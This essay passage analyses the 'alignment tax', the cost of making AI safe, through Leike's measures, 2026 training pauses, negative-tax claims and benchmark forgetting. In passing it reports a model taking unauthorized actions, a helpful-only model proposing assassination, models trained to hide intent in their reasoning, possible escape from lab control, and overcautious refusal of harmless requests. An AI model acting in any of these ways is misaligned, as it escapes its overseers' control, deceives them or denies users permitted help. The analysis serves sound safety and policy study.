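Both assumptions are generous. A model that gets a problem wrong once is more likely than average to get it wrong again, and somebody has to build and run the checker. More computing also cannot make up for some losses, such as when a model refuses a harmless request every time it is asked. Leike's measure works for skills that have become less reliable, but not for uses that a developer has blocked.

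### What the tax is worth in months of progress

Extra computing matters less if computing power and models quickly become cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated the rate of decline in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. They found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test, cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004.

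At the later price, a 100% tax adds 0.04 cents to each question. That is too little for a student to notice, but it would raise a company's bill for a billion questions from $400,000 to $800,000.

This trend also makes it possible to express a tax as time. The calculation is only an illustration, and neither Leike nor Epoch AI made it. If prices fall 13-fold a year, an aligned model that needs extra computing costs as much today as an untaxed model with the same score cost some months ago:

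months behind = 12 × ln(1 + tax) / ln(13)

For a tax of 100%, this is 12 × 0.693 / 2.565, or about 3.2 months. For a tax of 30%, it is about 1.2 months.

The rate of 13-fold is an average over time. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, and at 4.7-fold a year two years later. The same tax is therefore worth more months when it applies to an older ability:

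| Tax (extra computing) | Months behind if prices fall 75-fold a year | 13-fold a year | 4.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| 1,000% | 6.7 | 11.2 | 18.6 |

The aligned model stays 3.2 months behind its rival for as long as the tax remains at 100%. Waiting doesn't remove the tax, because the rival's prices also fall while the developer waits.

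The calculation assumes that prices follow the amount of computing a model needs, which is only partly true. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition brings the price down. A commenter on their article pointed out that investors are covering AI companies' losses, which also lowers prices.

Converting the tax into months of delay also assumes that the price of the skill that alignment damaged falls at the average rate. If the price falls 19-fold a year, the fastest rate, which was for mathematics, a 100% tax equals a delay of 2.8 months. If it falls 7-fold, the slowest rate, which was for games, the delay is 4.3 months. The rate may be different for work that resembles none of these benchmarks. Another commenter expected the price of finished, checked work to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year, because it includes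 failed attempts and a person who approves the result. If so, the same percentage tax would put a developer further behind.

### Ten percent in a market and tenfold in research

Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Many businesses connect their software to a language model through an interface called an API, and they can easily switch to another company's API. If one model costs 10% more than an equally good rival, it could lose many customers in the long run.

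A 10% tax, though, is worth only about two weeks by the calculation above. Rival models are rarely equally good, and their prices can change by much more than 10% within a few months, so a customer could easily overlook a 10% tax. Leike's worry applies better to older, more standardized abilities, because several companies can supply those equally well and customers may choose on price alone.

Leike was much less worried about AI systems that do alignment research. These systems don't have to win customers from a rival, and he thought everyone should share what they discover. Suppose a new AI system costs $1 billion to develop, and the automated research needed to align it would cost $10 million, or 1% of that, without any tax. If aligning the AI researchers themselves adds 1,000% to their computing, the research costs another $100 million, which brings the total to $110 million, or 11% of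 the development cost. A tax this high would ruin a commercial product, but it is affordable here because it applies to a small part of the budget.

This works only if the tax stays about the same from one generation of AI to the next. Leike warned that the taxes will compound if each generation has a much higher performance tax than the last.

Leike also considered the possibility that researchers need to find just one method, which would then work for all later systems. In that case, the tax is acceptable if people can raise enough money in time to pay for the whole search, including the tax. If the search would cost $1 billion without a tax and people could raise $50 billion, they could afford a tax that multiplied the cost by 10 but not by 100. He thought a performance tax of 10 or even 100 times might be tolerable, depending on the numbers.

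Leike's argument leaves out competition for chips inside the company. Research systems need the same chips as products and capabilities research, so a manager who approves a 1,000% tax on alignment work has to take the computing power from something else. The argument still holds if the work is a small enough part of the budget, but the company's rivals affect the manager's decision.

Delay is a separate problem because money can't always shorten it. Leike wrote that if alignment research fell behind, people would have to slow or pause AI progress, which he expected to be very hard to coordinate. Capabilities research appears to have sped up since then. According to an Associated Press report that ABC News published in November 2026, the nonprofit METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers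 thought much of the speedup came from AI assistance.

### Pauses and reassigned engineers in the summer of 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was pausing some model work because of safety concerns. Its upcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue. Both companies were preparing to go public, and Axios said the disagreement could put them on different release schedules.

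About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own. It had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). The company also moved about 150 product engineers to teams working on security, reliability and privacy, according to *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026). Its product teams stopped developing new features, and the reassigned teams had to meet security targets before they could return to their old work.

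In Leike's scheme, moving the engineers is a development tax. Their salaries are a poor measure of it, because Anthropic would have paid them anyway. The loss is the features they would otherwise have built, which customers went without and Anthropic could not sell. A benchmark tests the model, so it would not detect a feature missing from the product around it. Not all of this loss is due to safety, since even a company careless about safety wants a reliable product and tries to protect its models from theft.

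### Six weeks before training

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced further measures in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei rejected a full stop to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued that companies needed to slow down. Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights, the numbers a thief would have to copy to steal the model. No incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if safety progress in January was unsatisfactory.

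He called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month gap. By the same illustrative arithmetic, it would be as bad as a tax of about 34% on computing, if the delay in training delayed release equally.

Anthropic's delay clearly fits Leike's general definition, but it came before pretraining began, and his time-to-deployment tax counts only the time from a pretrained model to an aligned one. A benchmark would not show the delay either. The model that Anthropic starts training in January may well score higher than one it could have started in November, because its researchers will have had six more weeks to improve the design.

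It is not obvious who loses from the delay. Customers wait longer for a better model, and Anthropic may lose some of them to a competitor. Shareholders would normally lose too, but ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and a share price can jump for many reasons, so the rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay, but it is no sign that they expected it to be expensive.

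Some readers doubted that the pause would cost Anthropic anything. In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. If so, the tax would be close to zero, because the right baseline is what the company would have done without the safety concern, but outsiders can't see that schedule. Another commenter replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover, an insider would probably expose it. A third noted that the company was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work, which would be costly even if the delay were not.

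The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thought this estimate slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic continues its other research during the delay.

Amodei and Lifland measured different things, so both could be right. A product can be six weeks late while dangerous AI arrives only three days later. Postponing dangerous AI was not the main purpose of the delay, so the six weeks could be well spent even with little effect on the forecast, if Anthropic uses them to make its weights much harder to steal. Nobody outside the company can yet judge whether it will do this.

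### Fourteen days after training

Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei presented this as an experiment and suggested that the law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He wanted to limit how quickly AI could speed up its own development.

Benchmark scores do not reflect this wait. The model is the same on the fifteenth day as on the first, so it gets the same scores apart from random noise, and the tax in the benchmark sense is zero. But Anthropic loses two weeks of its best model's help with capabilities research. Customers need not lose anything at first, because the rule covers only that research, but they get the next model later than they could have.

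The loss is smaller than it sounds, because the company's researchers can go on using the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model with waits of different lengths. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) Their results and Lifland's differ partly because they measure the delay to different milestones:

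| Length of wait | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | AI does all AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 to 90 days | AI does all AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
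| 60 to 90 days | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

Lifland's figures for the 14-day wait assume that it stays in force while AI takes over AI research, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. All the estimates come from one model of a process that nobody has observed, and Lifland described his figures for the longer wait as highly uncertain. Still, they suggest that a wait can cause a delay longer than the wait itself, because it applies again to each new AI model. Although the 14-day wait sounds like a smaller sacrifice than the six-week delay before pretraining, the estimates suggest that it would postpone dangerous AI by more.

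Critics thought Anthropic was giving up too little. In his earlier essay, Amodei had argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock concluded that his proposals would not gain that much time. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought Amodei was offering to slow to 85, when the only safe course was to stop. If Häggström is right, the alignment tax on a responsible company is far higher than anything Anthropic has agreed to accept, and the 14 days measure only how much the company is willing to give up.

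### Models that nobody can buy

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that pausing launches was one of several voluntary safety measures in the CEO's essay. A benchmark could be misleading here because the withheld model may have excellent scores, and safety training may not have lowered any of them, but customers still can't use it.

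In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought researchers would find a solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

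For a customer, the loss is the difference between the best model on sale and the best one in the laboratory. Leike's conversion can't measure this loss, because no amount of extra computing gives a customer access to a model that the company won't sell. If a model is too dangerous to release unaligned and nobody knows how to align it, the alignment tax is, for now, all the revenue it could have earned from the public.

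A company that withholds a model can limit its losses by using the model for its own research or by selling the results without selling access. But internal use also reduces the safety gained, since a model that escapes control inside a laboratory is dangerous too. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when doing so was costly.

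OpenAI has adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, a spokesperson said. There is no figure for this possible cost. If the requirements delay a finished model, OpenAI loses sales and its customers wait, but the delay does not lower the model's scores. If every model passes on schedule, the only cost is the work of checking.

### When rivals slow down too

How much these measures cost a company depends heavily on its competitors. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 pledge never to train a model without adequate safety measures already in place, and promised instead to match its competitors' efforts, according to The Next Web. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Leike had predicted almost exactly this for a competitive market without universal standards.

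By the autumn, the leading companies had signed a joint letter about pacing AI development, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some of their work. If two rivals each lose six weeks, neither falls behind the other, but their customers wait longer and the benefits of better AI, such as new medicines, come later. Both could also lose ground to developers that have not slowed down. Amodei estimated that American models were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers continued at full speed, a shared delay of six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead that size.

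## The claim that the tax is negative

Competing AI companies would need fewer promises from each other if safety work improved their products. Some writers think it does, and call the effect a negative alignment tax or an alignment bonus. They use the name for three different claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Some benchmark scores rise after fine-tuning | The same tests, scored the same way, before and after |
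| Customers prefer the fine-tuned model | People comparing answers without knowing which model wrote them, or choosing which model to pay for |
| Building AI that is safe at high capability also makes it more capable | A safe and highly capable system that beats anything a rival could build for the same money by leaving the safety out |

The claim about scores is true. Anthropic's larger models did better on several tests after the company aligned them in 2021 and 2022. But they were compared with base models, so the gains mainly show that a company can make an assistant without ruining its test results. There is also good evidence that customers prefer the fine-tuned model. The claim about highly capable AI matters most, because if it is true, competition favors safety. But it has the least direct evidence, and its supporters often cite test scores and customer preferences instead.

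### Why customers prefer an assistant

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike wrote that base models are hard to use because "they aren't trying to help you". He reported that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, and thought they probably still would if OpenAI used a lot of extra computing on the base model's answers. By his measure, which converts lost performance into extra computing, this is a strongly negative tax.

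The best-known evidence is that Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. To make the comparison fair, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for an introductory text that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions, and the team used the best one they found. The contractors still preferred the small InstructGPT. InstructGPT's advantage also held on requests that customers had originally written for GPT-3, and with contractors who had not helped produce the training data.

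The researchers also compared the full-sized InstructGPT with several other versions of GPT-3. FLAN and T0, in the last two rows, are collections of standard language tasks with written instructions.

| Rival model | How often contractors preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with an introductory text | 71% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on contractors' answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% |
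| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% |

The introductory text removed about two-fifths of InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3, measured from a 50% preference rate. The contractors were therefore partly rewarding convenience, some of which a skilled user could get from the base model.

They also rewarded qualities that matter for safety. On tasks that called for using only the text provided, such as summarizing, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Customers who need accurate summaries and researchers who worry about dishonest AI both want models to make things up less often.

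But the table leaves out the most important rival, a model trained with RLHF by a company that doesn't care about safety and rewards whatever its customers like. InstructGPT was fairly close to such a model, because OpenAI put helpfulness first in training. However, the contractors' instructions to favor truthful and harmless answers may have lost the other models some votes. The results are strong evidence that people want a model that follows instructions, but not that they want one that refuses some of them.

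### AE Studio's case

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, argued for a broader claim in *The case for a negative alignment tax* (September 2024). Its argument has four steps:

1. Companies have a trillion-dollar incentive to build more powerful AI, so a safety plan that ignores this is unrealistic.
2. A method with no tax gives a company no reason to avoid it. A method that improves the product is better still, because even a company with no interest in safety has a reason to use it.
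3. A few existing methods improve safety and capability together, if only weakly.
4. Researchers should look for stronger ones, especially among neglected ideas.

In the best case AE Studio could imagine, somebody would find a technique that removed the risk of AI destroying humanity and improved AI so much that nobody could compete without it.

Most of the argument depends on the third step, for which AE Studio's main example was RLHF. RLHF made models less toxic and much better at conversation, and the leading companies all adopted it, probably because they needed it to compete. GPT-4 is both more useful and more aligned than its base model, which AE Studio called the opposite of what you would expect if alignment carried a tax.

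Usefulness and alignment are partly the same thing, which weakens this example. The EA Forum post *Alignment and capabilities* illustrates this with chess. If alignment means doing what the programmer intends, and the programmer intends the program to win, a program that wins more often is more aligned by definition. One of AE Studio's readers described what a real tax might look like. The base model would occasionally write professional code with a deliberate security hole in it, while the trained model would reliably write beginner's code without one. Many customers would still prefer the trained model, although it had lost ability.

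AE Studio's second example was process supervision, which rewards a model for each step of its reasoning instead of only for the final answer. The company pointed to OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which did four times as well on a hard test of resisting users' tricks. A reader replied that OpenAI had not disclosed in its documentation whether it used process supervision on o1. Training in reasoning also does not reliably make a model safer, since the reasoning model that Huang and colleagues studied had become much more willing to answer harmful questions.

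AE Studio was most excited about "prosocial" AI, which would treat other people's interests as part of its own goals. Such a system would have to predict how its decisions affected others. This might make it a better colleague, and AE Studio expected that it would not want to kill everyone. If one mechanism had both effects, it would fit the claim about highly capable AI better than RLHF does. This is still a hypothesis, and the ability to understand other people can also be used to deceive them.

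A reader objected that an agent will achieve less of one goal if it must also serve another. AE Studio answered that other people's goals should be the agent's own, so that it would have no separate goal to sacrifice. This may be a good way to design an AI, but it doesn't remove the cost to its owner. If a company wants profit, an AI that also cares about its competitors' employees will sometimes make less money than one that doesn't.

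AE Studio itself called the negative tax "fairly speculative and optimistic". It acknowledged that nobody yet had a robust technique of this kind, and that companies might present ordinary capabilities research as safety work.

### What the alignment researchers said

The argument grew out of a survey. AE Studio had asked alignment researchers whether they agreed with two statements, and reported that most did not:

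| Statement | Share who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done | About 70% |
| Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals | About 65% |

The researchers had overestimated how hostile their colleagues were to capabilities work. AE Studio took this as a sign that people in the field had thought too little about how alignment and capabilities work relate.

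These answers are weak evidence for a negative tax. As a reader pointed out, "some probability" could be tiny, and "mutually exclusive" means progress on one goal rules out any progress on the other. Someone who thought safety made every AI system 20% more expensive could still disagree with both statements. The sample was also not random. AE Studio found almost all of its roughly 125 alignment researchers by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and offered to give $40 to charity for each eligible response.

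*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, which gave AE Studio's first interpretation of the survey, suggested that researchers saw capabilities advancing so fast that alignment work was unlikely to speed them up much further. That interpretation had little to do with bonuses. Roughly two-thirds of the researchers also seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development, so they can't have had much faith that competition would make AI safe.

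### Solar panels and fighter jets

In February 2025, AE Studio made a more confident case to policymakers who saw safety as a drag on American companies. *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* declared that "on balance, alignment is not a cost". It compared alignment to solar power, which fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30 by 2025, and cited the conservative city of Georgetown, Texas, which switched to renewable energy in 2015 because wind and solar offered lower and steadier costs. Three days after the article appeared, Judd Rosenblatt, the company's chief executive, published a version for conservatives, *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, which used the F-16 as its analogy instead. Military leaders had at first dismissed the idea of a light, agile fighter, but the plane outfought heavier ones and air forces around the world bought it.

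Neither comparison supports the conclusion very well. Solar power was expensive for decades before research and government support made it cheap, so its history suggests that a tax can disappear after somebody has paid it for a long time. An AI company with a rival six weeks behind can't wait that long. Buyers of electricity also get the same product from a solar panel as from a coal plant, so they need only compare prices, but nobody can easily check whether a very capable AI is safe. The disagreement over the F-16 was about how to improve performance, and its designers were right that keeping it light would make it fight better.

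Both essays list ten papers as evidence, but many of these have little to do with safety. One trained models to criticize wrong solutions to mathematics problems, and matched the results of much more expensive training with only about 50,000 examples. Another had a model repeatedly combine and refine its own answers to planning problems. A company with no interest in safety would still want to use either technique. Only two of the ten summaries mention harmlessness. The list even includes Lin and colleagues' study of model averaging, which reduced the alignment tax without eliminating it.

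The clean-energy essay concedes in a footnote that such methods are "highly unlikely to be sufficient" for superintelligent systems, and that improving today's models may give them new ways to get around human oversight. This concession doesn't affect the claim about today's products, but it abandons much of the claim about AI that is safe at high capability.

AE Studio wanted the government to offer computing credits, grants or contracts to companies that used the best alignment methods. One reader asked whether officials could tell alignment work from capabilities work under another name. The post *What just happened?* argues that even OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic failed to keep the two apart, and that they twisted the concept of "alignment research" toward boosting capabilities. If so, companies would be most tempted to call a method alignment when it also improves capability.

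### A safety dividend

In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) proposed basing safety on an AI's ability to reason logically, so that safety would grow stronger as the AI became more intelligent. They rejected aligning AI with human values because people disagree about values and because an AI that keeps improving will also get better at escaping constraints that others impose on it.

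They started from a 1978 argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth. Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and well-being, and so must claim a right to them. Because the claim rests only on being an agent with purposes, anyone who makes it must grant the same right to every other such agent or contradict themselves. If this is correct, it binds an AI as much as a person, and an AI that reasons better should be less likely to miss it.

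Kornai and colleagues therefore promised a "safety dividend" instead of an alignment tax, claiming that the more rational a system is, the more capable and the safer it will be. They expected competition to help because more rational systems would outcompete less rational ones.

In 2019, other researchers used a computer to check a formal version of Gewirth's argument. Their check is good evidence that the conclusion follows from the premises, but it can't show that the premises are true. The step from needing something to having a right to it is especially doubtful. An AI might accept that it needs electricity without concluding that anyone has a duty to supply it.

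Recognizing a moral truth also doesn't guarantee acting on it. Kornai and colleagues acknowledged that people who know they shouldn't eat another slice of cheesecake often want to anyway. They left open whether an AI's reasoning should control its drives or the reverse, and proposed experiments to find out, using AI systems that could only prove theorems. This restriction is a sensible precaution but also a large alignment tax, since a rival's system could meanwhile write software or run a business. The dividend could come only after the researchers trusted their system enough to let it do more.

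### Alignment windfalls

People at Elicit, a company that makes an AI research assistant, have a more modest version of the idea. They call an investment an "alignment windfall" if a company expects it both to help align very powerful AI and to raise the company's profits over the next 3 to 12 months. If the investment would lower profits over that period, they call it an "alignment tax".

Elicit's product is their main example. It divides a research task into small steps, as scientists do in a systematic review of studies, so that people can supervise each step. Customers stake their reputations on the results, so they pay for accuracy, and a more transparent system is also a better product. Elicit has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound for customers who can recognize a wrong answer.

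Whether a safety measure is a tax or a windfall can depend as much on the law as on the technology. Suppose a set of safety tests costs a company $3 million and saves it $1 million in complaints, a tax of $2 million. If a new law fines companies $5 million for skipping the tests, a company that runs them ends up $3 million better off than one that doesn't, even though the AI is the same. A rival in a country without the law still saves $2 million by skipping them.

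Public opinion can have a similar effect, as when Volvo built its brand on the safety of its cars. Companies can also miss windfalls because they don't know about them, particularly startups that plan only a month or two ahead. The idea is therefore a good reason to publicize safety measures that pay for themselves. It helps much less with a danger that would appear only after several years, because a company that prevented it would see no benefit within 12 months.

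### What a rival can leave out

Even a negative tax may not protect a careful company if a rival can copy the part of a method that improves the model and skip the rest. Suppose a base model scores 60 on a test of general ability. Training it to be helpful adds 8 points, and training it to be harmless then removes 3. The careful company's model scores 65, while a rival that skips the harmlessness training gets 68.

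| Model | Score | Compared with the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60 | 0 |
| Rival's model, trained only to be helpful | 68 | +8 |
| Careful company's model, trained to be helpful and harmless | 65 | +5 |

The careful company can truthfully report a bonus of 5 points, because its model scores 5 points higher than the base model. In the benchmark sense, that is a tax of −5. But the rival's model scores 3 points higher than the careful company's, so the tax is 3 when the baseline is the product a careless company would actually sell.

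Developers can train a model to be helpful without training it to be harmless. Nathan Labenz, who tested GPT-4 before its release, used a version that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful and found it "totally amoral". It once suggested targeted assassination as a way to slow AI progress. OpenAI could hardly have sold that version to the public, so the harmlessness training had a commercial value that the invented scores leave out. But this value gives a company reason to prevent embarrassing answers, and safety may require much more than that.

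One of AE Studio's readers made a similar point about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. An agent becomes more capable if it pauses before acting to consider whether its plan will work and what it will cost. It can use the same technique to consider whether the plan is ethical, but that takes slightly longer, so the ethical check still has a small positive tax. The reader thought the same applied to RLHF, since rewarding only helpful answers would probably produce a model at least as capable.

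AE Studio replied that some techniques can serve either safety or capability, while others inherently improve both, and that RLHF was the best example of the second kind. It also thought it a stretch to count refusals as lost capability, given how much else RLHF changes. The distinction is useful, but RLHF is a poor example of it, because OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4 shows that a developer can keep most of the benefits without the harmlessness. AE Studio needs a technique whose safety and capability effects can't be separated, so that a rival who removed the 3-point loss would also lose the 8-point gain.

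One candidate is to rewrite the text a base model trains on, so that the model learns values together with facts from the start. This could make the two much harder to separate later. A rival could still avoid the values by training on ordinary text. In related experiments, *Alignment Pretraining* also found an average loss of 2 to 4 points.

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in 2025 and 2026 that added safety training to models that were already assistants. Huang and colleagues' reasoning model lost 7 or 31 points, depending on the safety data, but Sun and colleagues made models safer without reducing their general reasoning ability. Better methods can evidently shrink the loss, perhaps to zero. Neither result clearly shows that safety training alone makes a model more capable in general.

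Another reader warned AE Studio against optimism even if alignment work usually makes AI more useful. The reader argued that humanity's survival depends on whether a friendly AI powerful enough to transform the world is harder to build than a dangerous one. Alignment research could improve thousands of products and still leave the dangerous AI easier to build. AE Studio agreed, but replied that a technique good enough to draw developers away from unsafe designs would probably reduce the danger.

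### Trade-offs that would remain

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that trade-offs between safety and capability are unavoidable in AGI. He compares each to a dial that a developer can turn toward "more safe but less capable" or the other way. His examples are fairly ordinary:

- Testing a system takes staff, money and computing power that could go into building the next one.
- An AI that may carry out only plans that people understand will act more slowly, and can't use a good plan that nobody understands.
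- Access to the internet, money and extra computers lets an AI do more, and also lets it do more damage if something goes wrong.
- An AI that strictly follows laws and social customs must give up some actions that would have worked very well.

Byrnes would reject a safety method outright only if the safe AI could never do some things that an unsafe AI could, no matter how many resources went into it, and was also too limited to help with advanced safety research. Otherwise he wants the tax to be as low as possible, because people are more likely to comply with a tax of 0.1% than with one of 80%. He also expects that some form of enforcement will be needed. A commenter on his post thought that enforcement deserved more attention than the size of the tax, and that the most useful safety measures were those that outsiders could easily check.

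AE Studio accepts that trade-offs would remain, but claims that a good technique can improve the whole range of choices. To use invented scores out of 100, an old method might give a system 50 for both safety and capability. A new method might allow either 60 for both, or 30 for safety and 80 for capability. A careful developer could choose the first setting and improve on both measures, while a careless developer who wants only capability could choose the second.

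Byrnes noted that some testing improves a product, which explains how people can look at the same company and disagree about the sign of the tax. Suppose the first month of tests finds faults that would have cost the company $5 million in sales, the second breaks even, and the third costs $4 million in delay and uncovers only rare dangers. Compared with no testing, the three months leave the company $1 million better off, so the tax is −$1 million. But a company interested only in profit would test for one month and be $5 million better off. The alignment tax, in the cost-of-safety sense, is the $4 million difference between testing for three months and testing for one.

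The example assumes that companies know which safety measures are profitable. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a common assumption that developers will sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness and will choose the measures that add the most safety for that sacrifice. It warns that real developers may not choose so efficiently. They might skip a profitable safety measure, in which case someone could still make the kind of discovery that AE Studio and Elicit hope for.

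Companies' decisions about their safety teams are harder to reconcile with a negative tax. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes spending on safety and on capability as substitutes, and cites the closing of safety teams at major AI labs as evidence that the companies are trying to minimize the tax. If those teams' work had paid for itself, closing them was a business mistake. Managers may have made that mistake, or they may have judged correctly that research on the dangers of future AI would not improve the next product.

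## What a small benchmark loss shows about the cost of safety

In 2022, Anthropic reported that aligning its larger models had essentially no cost to performance. LessWrong holds that with a tax of zero, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. A reader who comes across both statements could easily combine them into an argument:

1. Fine-tuning costs a large model few benchmark points, if any.
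2. Fine-tuning makes the model aligned.
3. Aligned AI is therefore cheap.

Few researchers would state the argument this bluntly, and Anthropic warned against extrapolating in its paper. But people can easily make the argument by accident, because "alignment tax" can mean both the lost points in the first line and the whole cost of safety in the third.

The first line is often true, although it depends on the tests and the baseline. But a small loss can hide large changes, because an average score falls only by the difference between what a model forgets and what it learns. If a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, then forgets 90 of those answers and learns 80 new ones, its score falls from 70% to 69%. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues object to such averages in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), because remembering one US president does not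 make up for forgetting another.

Researchers compared almost 30 models before and after training, question by question, and subtracted the changes that lucky guesses would cause. A model that guesses at random on a four-option test has about a 19% chance of getting a given question right the first time and wrong the second. Turning base models into assistants caused low to moderate forgetting, worst on questions about culture and general knowledge, but improved mathematics. Larger models forgot less. The averages therefore hide some losses, but these are modest.

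### What "aligned" means in each line

The second line is true only if "aligned" means something fairly narrow. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines alignment quality as the share of answer pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. If it does so for 850 of 1,000 pairs, its alignment quality is 85%. The model doesn't have to write an answer or take any action in this test, so a high score shows only that it has learned which answers people like.

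Jha and colleagues distinguish three concepts that researchers call "AI alignment":

| Concept | What has to be aligned | When it counts as misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | A model's measurable behavior | Its answers fall short of the most competent ones possible |
| Social judiciousness | AI systems as people actually use them | They create or worsen harmful trends in society |
| Takeover avoidance | What a very capable future AI is trying to bring about | It pursues effects in the world that people don't want |

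They put InstructGPT under task reliability. Yudkowsky and Christiano were mainly worried about takeover. With these meanings written out, the argument looks quite different:

1. Fine-tuning costs a large model few benchmark points, if any.
2. Fine-tuning makes the model better at doing what its developers want.
3. An AI that will never try to take power from people is therefore cheap.

The conclusion no longer follows unless we also assume that a model which does its tasks reliably today would also be safe if it were far more capable. Whether that is true is one of the main disagreements in the field.

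The meaning of "alignment" changed before the meaning of "alignment tax" did. According to Jha and colleagues, the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in research on AI takeover, and other academics and companies then used it for other purposes. An informal essay, *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’*, argues that talk of a single "Alignment Problem" conflates several different problems, such as preventing a takeover and making an AI's reasoning understandable to people.

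Jha and colleagues also claim that the same intervention can serve one kind of alignment and harm another. For instance, a developer can train a reasoning model to keep anything offensive or suspicious out of its written reasoning. This makes the model more reliable at giving users what they want. But the training may leave the bad behavior in place and teach the model to hide its intent, which makes a takeover harder to prevent. If the model's benchmark scores stay the same, a company could still report that it had aligned the model with no alignment tax in the benchmark sense.

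Preventing social harm can conflict with reliability too. A recommendation system that gets people to click as often as possible does exactly what its designers asked, even if it makes users addicted or more polarized. Part of the difficulty is that testers can check whether a system does a particular task much more easily than they can check that it avoids every possible harm.

One objection is that these conflicts are rare, so progress on one kind of alignment usually helps with the others. Jha and colleagues accept that some methods, such as filtering the training data, help with several kinds, but say they have found no published argument that this is generally true. Their own argument is conceptual and shows that conflicts can happen, but not how common they are. They leave questions of frequency to future research, such as how often training that reduces factual errors also makes a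 model better at deceiving its overseers. Even if conflicts are rare, though, the argument from fine-tuning's small benchmark loss fails, because a method can leave the risk of takeover unchanged.

It also matters how much alignment the developer got for the lost points. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. Of these, a tax of 1 point measures at most the cost.

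### Safety tests that mostly measure ability

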